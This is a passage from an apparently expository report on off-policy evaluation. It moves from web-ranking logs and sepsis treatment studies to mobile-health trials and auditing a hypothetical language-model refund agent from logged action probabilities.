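News also goes out of date quickly. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it on the next two days without updating it. On the second day, its click rate was 73% of that of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day it was 46%. An estimate from a log describes the period the log covers. An auditor who uses last year's refund claims to predict next year's wrongful payments has to assume that people who make false claims will use the same methods.

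Microsoft later sold a similar service, Azure Personalizer. According to Taymanov's *Real World RL with Vowpal Wabbit and Azure Personalizer*, it ran on Vowpal Wabbit, the learning software inside the Decision Service. Customers could set what percentage of decisions to use for exploration and how many days of data to keep, and they could use the log to evaluate other policies. Microsoft announced in *Personalizer terminology* that it would accept no new users from 20 September 2023, and it pointed existing users to an open-source replacement. It set the service's retirement for 1 October 2026. The announcement gave no reason, so the closure is weak evidence about the method, but it leaves companies one fewer ready-made product for this kind of logging.

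### How logging goes wrong

MSN's editors sometimes lock an article in place, for example during breaking news. A typical logging system then incorrectly records the editors' article with the probability of the article the randomiser drew.

The same could happen at the refund desk. Suppose the randomiser approves 9,000 of 10,000 claims and escalates 1,000, as before, but a later rule automatically approves half of the escalated claims because the employees are overloaded. The log then contains 500 extra approvals, each recorded with the 0.1 probability of escalation. For the target policy "approve every claim", each of these gets a weight of 10 when it should get about 1. If 2% of approved claims are wrongful payments, the estimated rate is 3%.

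Agarwal and colleagues had run into several such faults, and they measured the damage by deliberately introducing them into MSN data. They corrupted the training portion of a day's log, trained a policy on it, and compared the policy's estimated performance on that portion with the estimate on held-out data. With correct data, the two estimates always agreed to within 5%.

| Fault | How they simulated it | Factor separating the two estimates |
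|---|---|---|
| A later rule overrides the action | Overrode 10% of the actions | 3.0 |
| The chosen action leaks into the recorded context | Added a marker for the chosen article | 8.7 |
| Part of the context changes after the decision | Replaced the reader's browsing history with default values in 20% of the data | 1.2 |
| Part of the context disappears | Removed readers' demographic details | 2.4 |
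| Outcomes arrive at different speeds | Moved clicks on two popular articles ahead of the rest | 1.3 |

These factors probably overstate the risk to an audit. The training program searches for whatever makes a policy look good, including errors in the log, whereas an auditor usually starts with a fixed rule such as "escalate every claim". But an auditor who tries many rules and reports the most striking one may also be picking a rule that stands out because of errors in the log.

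The last fault in the table is a particular danger with refunds. The retailer knows the outcome the same day when an employee refuses a false claim, but if the agent approves one, the retailer finds out only when it opens the box, perhaps 41 days later. An auditor who stops counting outcomes after a month would miss many of the agent's wrongful payments and conclude that escalation achieves less than it does. The remedy, as at MSN, is to use the same waiting period for both actions and make it long enough for the slower one.

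### Estimates compared with real traffic

Even a correct log can give poor estimates. The advertising company Criteo released a log of 103 million banner ads with the probability of each. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) used this log for testing. Each banner held one to six products. Criteo's system drew them one after another, with higher-scoring products more likely to be drawn, so a banner's probability was found by multiplying the probabilities of its separate draws.

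Lefortier and colleagues checked whether the importance weights averaged 1, as they should if the logging system could show every banner and the log is accurate. For a target policy that picks products uniformly at random, the average was 0.98 with one product per banner, 0.37 with five and 0.51 with six. The 99% confidence interval for the five-product average was about 0.26 to 0.49, well below 1.

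An incorrect log could produce such a shortfall, but so could chance when some weights are enormous. The uniform policy would often show banners that Criteo's system was extremely unlikely to show. Very few of these appear even in a log this size, so the average leaves out the rest of their weight. A confidence interval computed from the logged records cannot account for the missing ones.

For five-product banners, the estimated click rate of the uniform policy depended far too much on the choice of estimator. It was 0.59% with plain weighting and 1.57% with self-normalised weighting. Lefortier and colleagues limited their further tests to one-product banners.

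Nobody ran the uniform policy live, so analysts can use the Criteo data to catch a bad estimate but not to confirm that an estimate is right. Open Bandit, a later public data set from the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO, is better suited to confirming estimates. ZOZO ran two policies side by side, so an analyst can estimate the click rate of one from the log of the other and compare the estimate with the actual click rate.

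In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues at Meta (2026) made a comparison of this kind without any logged probabilities. They explain that in a large advertising system, auctions, caching and business rules change the ranking model's choices, so the probability of the final ad is usually unrecorded and often not well defined. They trained a classifier to predict which policy had produced each ad, and used its predictions to estimate the weights. If the classifier estimates that an ad is three times as likely to have come from the candidate policy as from the logging policy, the ad gets a weight of 3.

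Meta had run the logging policy and five candidates on separate shares of live traffic, so the true click rates were known. The doubly robust estimates were off by about 2% on average, those from plain weighting by about 4%, and those from outcome models alone by 12% to 14%. Choosing the best candidate was harder. The most successful method, a doubly robust one, picked it in 44% of 50 random subsamples, compared with 20% for guessing. An outcome model trained on the reweighted log estimated click rates for its two leading candidates that were only 0.15% apart on average, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues concluded that Meta should use a live test to make the choice.

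An error of 2% would matter a great deal to an auditor ranking two versions of an agent that behave almost alike, but little to one asking whether escalation cuts wrongful payments from 2% of claims to 0.5%.

Estimates were less reliable when overlap was poor. In Malmir and colleagues' simulations, where they knew the true values, plain weighting picked the best policy in 71% of trials when overlap was high and 60% when it was low. Their best doubly robust method picked it in 90% of trials at low overlap. They also proved a bound on the direct method's error. One term in the bound depends on how often a candidate policy takes actions that are rare or absent in the log. That term does not shrink as the log grows, and they propose running a live test whenever it is too large.

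Estimating missing probabilities from the log is risky. *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that in data from a video recommendation service, the items with the lowest estimated probabilities also had the most uncertain estimates, because they appeared least often. Records of these items also get the largest weights.

Binshuang Li's *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) used simulated logs to test how estimating probabilities, instead of recording them, affects the evaluation of rules that treat a fixed share of people with the highest scores. Plain weighting failed the benchmark's accuracy standard in 6.3% of test conditions with exact probabilities, and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones. Doubly robust estimates hardly changed. Poorly estimated probabilities also made effective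 sample size misleading as a warning of inaccurate estimates. With exact probabilities, about 85% of the time a condition that failed had a lower effective sample size than one that passed. With a poor model of the probabilities, this fell to 5%, so failing conditions nearly always looked safer than passing ones. Recording the true probability takes a few bytes per decision, and no later analysis fully replaces it.

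### When the system never randomised

Many companies have years of logs from deterministic systems, and researchers have looked for other sources of randomness in those logs. One source is how users click on ranked lists. A shop may always show the same three products in the same order, but different customers click on different ones.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* builds its weights from these clicks. The weight for a product is its click probability under the target policy divided by its click probability under the logging policy. In the worked example, the shop always shows products A, B and C in that order, and customers click on them with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A target policy that mixes several orders would show C near the top more often, changing the probabilities to 0.55, 0.39 and 0.48. A purchase of C therefore gets a weight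 of 0.48/0.2, or 2.4. Ordinary weighting can use only the target policy's probability of showing the logged order, which is 0.1, and has no data on the other five orders.

The estimate is unbiased if the click probabilities are right and if a customer who has clicked on a product is equally likely to buy it whatever else was on the page. In simulations, its bias stayed low even when the system treated 93% of users deterministically, while the standard estimators were badly biased. But a company that has always used one order has never seen how customers click under another, so it has to get the click probabilities from a model of how people read lists. An earlier method of this type, in *Inverse Propensity Score based offline estimator for deterministic ranking lists* (2022), used a model of how attention falls with position. Its estimates correlated strongly with live results in two industrial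 experiments but were off by a roughly constant amount. They are therefore accurate enough for choosing between rankings, but not for measuring how much harm one of them caused.

Neither method would help with the refund agent. A shopper can scroll past the first product and buy the third, but a customer whose claim the agent has approved can't choose escalation instead. The methods might suit an agent that offers people a list of options.

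Fixed thresholds provide another source of near-random variation, and the economists Narita and Yata turned it into a general method. The action probability for each case is the share of similar cases, within a small neighbourhood, that the rule would have acted on. For example, if a rule escalates claims above $200 and the neighbourhood extends $5 either side, a $199 claim is compared with claims from $194 to $204. The rule would escalate the top $4 of that $10 range, so the claim's escalation probability is 0.4. A $40 claim has a probability of 0 because its whole neighbourhood is below the limit.

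The method needs only the rule and the records from the operator, which is an advantage for an outside auditor. It fails if people can choose which side of the limit they fall on. Once customers learn that the agent pays any claim under $200 without review, dishonest ones will claim $199, and claims just below the limit will no longer resemble those just above it.

### Twitter's group without the ranked timeline

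The owners of the randomised systems described so far used them to answer commercial questions. Researchers also used Twitter's randomisation to study a question of public interest. When Twitter began ranking home timelines by predicted relevance in 2016, it left out a random 1% of users worldwide, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Twitter compared the two groups to improve its ranking. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) later used the same comparison to study whether the ranking favoured particular political parties.

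The group without ranking included nearly 2 million accounts active each day. Huszár and colleagues compared it with a random sample of 4% of the other users, whose posts were ranked, and counted how many people in each group saw a party's posts. A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The ranked group was about four times as large, so a party would have about four times as many viewers there if ranking had no effect. If 1,000 people in the unranked group and 8,000 in the ranked group saw a party's posts, ranking would have doubled the party's reach, an amplification of 100%.

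The study applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. In six of the countries, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. In the seventh, Germany, there was no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

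Huszár and colleagues also found, however, that party made no significant difference to the amplification of individual politicians. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each viewer once. If the ranking shows two politicians to many more people, their party gains more reach when those are different people than when they overlap. An auditor who published only one of these measures would mislead readers.

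Random assignment did not remove every source of error. The ranking influences what ranked users repost, and unranked users then see those reposts. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect. AI agents that trade with the same customers or draw on the same stock could similarly affect one another. Twitter also kept changing the ranking, partly in response to this experiment, so the study describes the system as it was in 2020.

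A permanent group like Twitter's is simpler than a log of action probabilities. It can also capture slow effects that Bing's page-by-page randomisation could not, because each person stays in the same group for years. But it compares only the two policies that Twitter ran, so it cannot show what a ranking with less political content would have done. A log with a random draw and a probability for each ranking decision might have shown that.

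It also depended on Twitter's consent. Most of the researchers worked for the company, and one was a paid consultant. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined the platform from outside, using data from February 2023. It had to rely on volunteers from an online panel, whose ranked and chronological timelines researchers had collected at the same moment. The ranking again gave right-leaning accounts a larger gain in visibility than left-leaning ones. It also increased the visibility of Elon Musk, who had bought the company a few months earlier. Collecting both timelines is a form of re-running, and it works without the company's help because Twitter offered every user the chronological version as well. A customer who asks an agent for a refund sees only the decision it made, and so has no second result to compare it with.

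## Sequences of decisions and the evidence from medicine

The refund agent has so far made one decision per claim, but agents often make many in a row. Doctors treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may likewise have to decide on fluids and drugs every few hours for days. Off-policy evaluation can handle such sequences, but each decision needs its own weight. Medical researchers have tried this method both with and without recorded probabilities.

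### One weight for each step

Suppose the refund agent first decides whether to ask for a second photograph, which it does with probability 0.2, and then approves or escalates the claim. Of 10,000 claims, the agent asks for a second photograph in 2,000. The new photograph looks doubtful in 400 of these, and the randomiser escalates them with probability 0.5. It escalates the other 1,600 with probability 0.1. The log therefore has 200 claims with doubtful photographs and 160 with ordinary ones in which the agent asked and then escalated.

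To estimate what would happen if the agent always asked and then escalated, the auditor multiplies the weights for the two decisions. A doubtful claim gets 1/0.2 × 1/0.5, or 10, and an ordinary one gets 1/0.2 × 1/0.1, or 50. With these weights, the 360 records represent all 10,000 claims, 2,000 doubtful and 8,000 ordinary. If employees wrongly paid 10 of the doubtful claims and 2 of the ordinary ones, the estimate is (10 × 10 + 2 × 50) / 10,000, or 2%. The raw rate among the 360 is higher, at 3.3%, because the agent escalated doubtful claims more often.

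The auditor cannot evaluate the second decision on its own, because the first decision changed its context. The second photograph exists only if the agent asked for it, and the request may have led some customers to drop false claims.

In general, let xₜ be everything the agent could see at step t, including the results of its earlier actions, and let wₜ be the importance weight for that step. Outcomes yₜ may arrive at any of the T steps. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give two weighting formulas for a single run, which the analyst then averages over all runs:

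trajectory estimate = (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T) × (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_T)

per-step estimate = Σₜ (w₁ × … × wₜ) × yₜ

Both are unbiased if the probabilities are right and there is overlap at every step. The per-step version leaves out the weights of later decisions, since these cannot have affected an earlier outcome. This reduces the variance, but according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the variance often remains too high even after self-normalising. When the only outcome comes at the end, as when a retailer opens a returned box or a patient leaves hospital alive, the two formulas are identical and the per-step version gives no benefit.

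Jiang and Li's doubly robust version works backwards from the last step. Here m(xₜ, aₜ) predicts the total outcome from step t onwards if the target policy makes all the later decisions, and m(xₜ, π) is the average of that prediction over the target policy's actions at step t. Starting from D = 0 after the last step,

Dₜ = m(xₜ, π) + wₜ × (yₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − m(xₜ, aₜ))

and D₁ is the estimate for the run. Each step is the one-decision estimator again, with the estimate for the rest of the run added to the outcome. Take a doubtful claim that the agent escalated and an employee wrongly paid. If the model correctly predicts 5% for such claims, D₂ is 0.05 + 2 × (1 − 0.05), or 1.95. With a prediction of 2% at the first step, D₁ is 0.02 + 5 × (1.95 − 0.02), or 9.67. A claim for which the agent never requested a second photograph has a weight of 0 at the first step and simply contributes the model's 2%.

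### How quickly the data run out

Suppose an agent makes 20 two-way choices in each run, each by a fair coin toss, and an auditor wants to evaluate one fixed sequence of choices. About one run in a million will match that sequence, because there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. A log of 10,000 runs would almost certainly contain no match.

The loss is severe even when the two policies are much more alike. If the agent takes the target policy's action with probability 10/11 at each step, the weight for a step is 1.1 when the actions match and 0 when they don't, and the average squared weight is also 1.1. Over 50 independent steps, the average squared weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A log of 10,000 runs then has an effective sample size of about 85, which is also the expected number of runs that match at all 50 steps.

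A good outcome model helps, but only up to a point. Jiang and Li proved that when the context is the whole history and the outcome comes at the end, no unbiased estimator can have a variance per run below

Σₜ E[ (w₁ × … × wₜ₋₁)² × Var(V(xₜ)) ]

where V(xₜ) is the expected final outcome given everything up to step t, and the variance comes from chance events since the previous decision, such as a customer's reply. The sum includes a last term for the outcome itself. A doubly robust estimator with perfect predictions reaches this limit exactly. It still contains the squared product of the weights, so even a perfect model cannot prevent the uncertainty from growing with the length of the run.

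The auditor can avoid the growth by asking a narrower question. The weight is 1 at every step where the target policy gives the recorded action the same probability as the logging policy did. For example, if the auditor asks what would have happened had the agent escalated at the payment step and otherwise behaved as usual, only the weight for that step differs from 1, however long the run.

### Weighting situations instead of histories

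Another way to avoid long products is to weight the situations a policy leads to. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, developed a method of this kind for sequences with no fixed end, where the variance of ordinary weighting can be infinite. It summarises each situation as a *state*, and the weight for a record is

(share of time the target policy would spend in the state / share the logging policy spent there) × wₜ

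For example, patients might have low blood pressure in 20% of the hours in a hospital's log, but only 10% under the target policy. The first factor would then be 0.5 for every hour of low blood pressure, regardless of the day. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) uses a similar ratio that gives less weight to later visits to a state.

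The method assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. If the state records only blood pressure, the method treats two patients with the same blood pressure as having the same prospects, even if one has already received several litres of fluid. The analyst must also estimate how much time the target policy would spend in each state, which nobody has observed. The final estimate can therefore be biased even when a randomiser's exact probabilities are known.

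This is a demanding assumption for a language-model agent, because an analyst who summarises the conversation so far may leave out something that mattered. (Long products are no easier to avoid, especially if every fragment of text counts as a step.)

### Estimating the probabilities of doctors' choices

In ordinary care, doctors don't assign treatments at random or record the probability of each choice, so researchers have to estimate the probabilities from patients' records. This is harder when treatment decisions come in sequence. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* gives the example of antidepressants. Women with severe depression are more likely to take them, so an analyst wants to compare women whose symptoms are equally severe. But taking the drug early in pregnancy affects later symptoms. Comparing only women with the same later symptoms would hide part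 of the early treatment's effect, while ignoring those symptoms would leave the later treatment's effect confounded by severity.

The epidemiologist James Robins developed *marginal structural models* to deal with this problem. Such a model describes how a population's average outcome would depend on the sequence of treatments it received. *Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies* explains that "marginal" refers to the population average and "structural" to the use of counterfactual outcomes. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, warn against confusing the model with inverse probability weighting, which is one popular way to fit it. A common version of the weight, which *Investigating the causal effect of socioeconomic status on quality of care* uses, is a product over time of

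P(treatment | earlier treatments, initial condition) / P(treatment | earlier treatments, condition up to now)

The denominator estimates the logging policy. The numerator acts as a target policy that does not depend on how the patient's condition has changed. Suppose 60% of patients with a given initial condition and treatment history get a drug, but 90% of those who have become worse get it. A patient who has become worse gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 if treated and 0.4/0.1 = 4 if untreated. After weighting, becoming worse no longer makes treatment more likely, so the analyst can compare patients whose symptoms differ.

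The weights are right only if the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. *Does being physically active prevent future disability in older people?* found a smaller benefit from exercise after this kind of adjustment, and calls that assumption unrealistic. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* warns that any unmeasured factor that influenced both would jeopardise its conclusions about HIV treatment.

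### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to recommend treatment for sepsis. In reinforcement learning, software searches for the policy with the best long-run results. Their AI Clinician suggests doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a database of hospital admissions in Boston. The developers divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states.

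In separate validation data, mortality was lower when doctors gave the doses the AI Clinician would have recommended. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* took this as a sign that AI-based dosing surpasses the lifetime experience of human clinicians many times over.

Three of the AI Clinician's developers also worked on a much more cautious paper, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). The team trained its own sepsis policy on the same database and examined how far the data could support an evaluation of it. The policy was deterministic, so a patient got a weight above zero only if the doctors' treatment had matched it in every four-hour block.

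On average, this was true of only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 blocks compared with 13 for all patients. Gottesman and colleagues then tried the deterministic policy closest to the doctors' own, which always chooses their most common treatment for a patient's state. Even this policy matched the treatment of only 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 blocks. Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, but the usual formula would give lower figures unless all the matching patients had equal weights.

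With so few patients, the estimates could be absurd. One self-normalised method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above the doctors' policy, the learned policy and random treatment. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards that estimate, and they were less ill to begin with.

Checking whether patients do better when their doctors agree with a policy is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose their policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but the curves were similar when they replaced the policy's recommendations with random doses or no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to do well. The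 same bias could explain why mortality was lower when doctors agreed with the AI Clinician.

The choice of states mattered too. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the original policy only 26% of the time. An analyst who weights by state must decide which of these groupings, if any, captures what matters about a patient.

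Later work has improved the methods, but the shortage of data remains. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used 18,377 stays from the same database and divided them into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. They estimated the doctors' probabilities from the treatments given to similar patients. They also capped large weights and mixed a little of the doctors' estimated policy into each target policy, so that fewer patients had a weight of zero. The test data contained about 2,750 stays, but the effective sample size for their more stable group of policies was 26 to 50 with one-hour steps and 306 to 341 with eight-hour steps. Longer steps mean fewer weights to multiply, but they hide changes in treatment within each step.

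Sun and Tang put survival under the doctors' own policy at 94.09%. Only one of the 16 policies in the more stable group had a 95% confidence interval entirely above that figure, and that interval's lower end was 94.12%. One such result among 16 is weak evidence of an improvement. During model selection, estimated survival was close to 100% for policies with small effective sample sizes and lower for those with larger ones. One policy in the less stable group had an estimated survival of 96.88% and an effective sample size of about 2.

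Other problems lie in the records themselves. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) points out that the treatments recorded in MIMIC-III may differ from those patients received because of late entries, mistakes and billing practices. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that grouping decisions into fixed time blocks can produce policies that perform poorly when timing is irregular. Standard evaluation on data grouped in the same way does not reveal this weakness.

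### Trials that set the probabilities in advance

In a *micro-randomised trial*, software repeatedly decides at random whether to offer each participant a small intervention, such as a message on their phone. The researchers know the probabilities because they, or an algorithm they designed, set them.

Researchers have run four such trials of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to be more active, since 2015, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026). *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) describes the first, in which 37 people used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) lists the probabilities as 0.3 for a suggestion to walk, 0.3 for a suggestion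 to sit less and 0.4 for nothing. The researchers chose these values so that people would get an average of three suggestions a day.

Trials like this usually estimate an *excursion effect*. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) defines it as the difference in a short-term outcome between sending and withholding the intervention at one decision point, given the person's recent history. Estimating this effect is one of the narrower questions that need only one weight.

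In later trials, a learning algorithm sets the probabilities. *Did we personalize?* (2023) describes a HeartSteps trial in which 91 people received messages with fixed probabilities for a week before an algorithm began setting them to increase the number of steps people took in the half hour after each decision. A common technique is *Thompson sampling*, which sends a message with roughly the probability that it would help, given the current evidence. As evidence accumulates, this probability can approach 0 or 1, which would leave later analysts without overlap.

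Two other trials used algorithms of this type. Oralytics sent prompts to encourage better toothbrushing, and MiWaves sent messages to help young adults use less cannabis.

| Trial | People | Days each | Decisions a day | Planned decisions | Probability of sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First HeartSteps trial | 37 | 42 | 5 | 7,770 | 0.6 |
| Oralytics | 79 | 70 | 2 | 11,060 | Set by an algorithm, within limits |
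| MiWaves | 122 | 30 | 2 | 7,320 | Set by an algorithm, within limits |

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) that Oralytics kept its probabilities away from 0 and 1 so that researchers could use the data to answer scientific questions afterwards. The system saved every probability, the random seeds and the code version. Reconstructing the probabilities later might have been difficult, because a phone or server update could force the team to change the code during the trial.

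The trial produced some evidence about when prompts work. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, examined 16 situations. For each one, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation, and compared the real algorithm's estimates with the simulated ones. Prompts seemed to help in the evening among people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They seemed not to help in the morning among people who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had used the app. In a third situation, the algorithm appeared to have learned that prompts helped, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance.

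Setting the probabilities in advance did not prevent faults. Oralytics saved the data of 7 of its 79 participants incorrectly, which made the data unusable. Its decision service also failed for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. During these failures, each phone used the last schedule of prompts it had received. When the service could not build a schedule normally, it chose each action with probability 0.5. This kept the data usable, because an analyst can calculate weights from that probability as long as the log records the switch.

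Other faults caused mismatches between the recorded decision and what the person received. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oralytics sent some participants blank schedules because one program did not wait long enough for another. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants without informing the algorithm, and one participant then received the option meant for another. MiWaves also crashed when its server ran out of memory. The teams recorded which people and decisions such problems affected so that analysts could account for them.

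### One decision or a whole course

Recorded probabilities solved the problem of hidden reasons for treatment choices in these trials. Researchers using MIMIC-III had no recorded probabilities, so hidden reasons could still bias their results, however carefully they modelled the doctors' behaviour.

Long sequences remain a problem. Suppose a researcher wants to use the first HeartSteps trial to evaluate a policy of always sending a suggestion. If everyone was available at every decision point, each decision matches this policy with probability 0.6, which gives about 4,660 matches out of 7,770. All five decisions in a day match with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, which gives about 121 matching days out of 1,554. For a full week, the probability falls to about 1 in 58 million, and the trial covered only 222 person-weeks, so the log almost certainly contains no full week of constant suggestions.

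Exact probabilities also would not have raised the number of matching patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data above 25. Each of the other patients had received at least one treatment that the policy would not have given, so their weight would have been zero whatever the doctors' probabilities were. There would have been more matches only if doctors had treated patients differently, and doctors cannot ethically give very ill patients treatments they believe to be wrong just to make a log more complete.

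The trials also had the advantage of quick outcomes, such as the number of steps someone walked in the next half hour. A single prompt probably has little effect on someone's teeth a year later, and many other things would obscure that effect. A refund agent's decision to pay or escalate a claim can matter much more, because it may determine whether the retailer loses the money, even if nobody opens the box for 41 days. For an agent with long runs, the auditor would do best to randomise at a few such decisions and estimate the effect of changing one at a time.

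## What counts as an action in a language-model agent

To randomise a few important decisions, an operator first has to define what the agent is choosing between. The model only writes text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. An analyst could define an action as a single token, the whole response, a tool call that orders a payment, or a choice from a short list such as "approve" and "escalate".

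| Action | Probability that exists | Who can calculate it | Overlap to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | The chance of that token, given all the text before it | Whoever runs the model | Good for one token, but it disappears over a long text |
| Whole response | The product of its token probabilities | Whoever runs the model and can see every token, including the reasoning | Almost none between different models |
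| Tool call with its arguments | The sum over every text that leads to that call | Nobody exactly, though repeated runs give an estimate | Fair for common calls, almost none for calls with free text in them |
| Choice from a short list | The probability the randomiser used | Anyone with the log | As much as the operator decides to provide |

### Tokens and whole responses

Suppose the agent begins a sentence with "I" or "We", each with probability 0.5, and the target policy chooses "I" with probability 0.55. The weights are 1.1 and 0.9, so the mean squared weight is 1.01, and this token reduces the effective sample size by only about 1%. But if a response contains 1,000 tokens with independent differences of this size, the mean squared weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A log of 10,000 responses then has an effective sample size below one, even though the choice between "I" and "We" has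 no effect on who gets a refund.

Treating the whole response as one action doesn't help, because its weight is the product of the same 1,000 token weights. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* measured how large the differences become on four sets of test tasks, including online shopping. The target policies were related to the models that produced the logs, but had been trained further and had random actions mixed in. When half the actions were random, the ratio of a run's probabilities under the two policies spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, depending on the task.

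Weighting each token separately avoids the product, but *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that token weights and whole-response weights are unbiased for different quantities. A token weight corrects for the choice of one token but not for the text before it. It therefore describes a new model taking over partway through the old model's response, which is rarely what an auditor wants to know.

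### Tool calls and the texts behind them

A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a refund of $85 on a particular order. The agent can reach the same call through many different texts. If u is a complete text that the model might write, including any reasoning, the probability of executed action a in context x is

μ(a | x) = Σᵤ p(u | x) × G(a | x, u)

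where p(u | x) is the model's probability of writing u, and G(a | x, u) is the probability that the surrounding software turns u into action a. G is usually 1 or 0. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* uses this formula for its agents and stores the model's text and the executed action separately. One of its shopping logs shows why both are needed. At one step the agent searched for a placeholder that it had failed to fill in, and at another it ran two commands together in a single string.

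Nobody can compute this sum exactly because there are far too many possible texts. The arguments also make exact matches between tool calls rare. If the refund tool has a field for a note to the customer, two runs that both refund $85 will probably contain different notes. An analyst can group all $85 refunds together, but the estimate then describes refunds with the kinds of notes this agent writes. A new agent that tells customers "we never check these" in its notes might have a very different effect on next year's claims.

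Li avoids free text by having ordinary code supply a fixed list of complete calls, with the arguments filled in. The list can still be too long. Li's discount tool accepts whole percentages from 1 to 100. If an operator spread a probability of 0.1 evenly over all 100 values, each would have a probability of 0.001 and a weight of up to 1,000. A list of three or four discounts would be much easier to evaluate.

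### Why a tool call's own probability can mislead

Suppose an agent reasons before it acts. In 30% of runs on any given claim, it concludes that it should pay, and then writes the refund call with probability 0.999. In the other 70%, it concludes that an employee should review the claim, and it almost never writes the refund call. The server reports 0.999 for each refund call, and the operator saves that figure as the action probability.

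An auditor wants to evaluate the policy "always refund", under which 2% of claims would be wrongful payments. Out of 10,000 claims, the agent refunds about 3,000, 60 of them wrongly. Weighting each wrongful payment by 1/0.999 gives an estimate of 60 × 1.001 / 10,000, or 0.6%, which is less than a third of the true rate. Using the correct probability of about 0.3 gives a weight of 3.33 and an estimate of 2%.

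The figure of 0.999 is accurate, but it is a *conditional* probability, the chance of the call once the model has written this particular reasoning. The auditor needs the *marginal* probability, the chance of the call averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written. If the reasoning counts as part of the context, the problem is a lack of overlap. The agent never refunds in 70% of contexts, which is why the weights average 0.3 instead of 1. As with the gift-card claims, self-normalising would be right only if the claims the agent escalated were like the ones it refunded.

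One remedy is to treat the reasoning and the call as a single action and weight the whole text. This is correct in principle when the target policy is another language model, but it brings back the very large weights of long responses. It also doesn't work for a simple rule such as "always refund", which specifies no reasoning.

Another remedy is to resample the reasoning. The operator reruns the model many times from the same saved context, stops each run before the call takes effect, and counts how often the model chooses a refund. With 100 reruns and a true probability of 0.3, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05. Rare actions are harder to measure, since an action with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 reruns.

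Instead of dividing by such a count, the analyst can rerun the model until it repeats the logged action. The number of reruns averages exactly 1/μ, so the analyst can use it as the inverse probability without introducing bias. For "always refund", only the refunded claims need reruns. They take an average of 3.3 reruns each, which is an average of one rerun per claim in the full log. Because the number of reruns is random, the mean squared weight is multiplied by 2 − μ, which is 1.7 here and almost 2 for rare actions.

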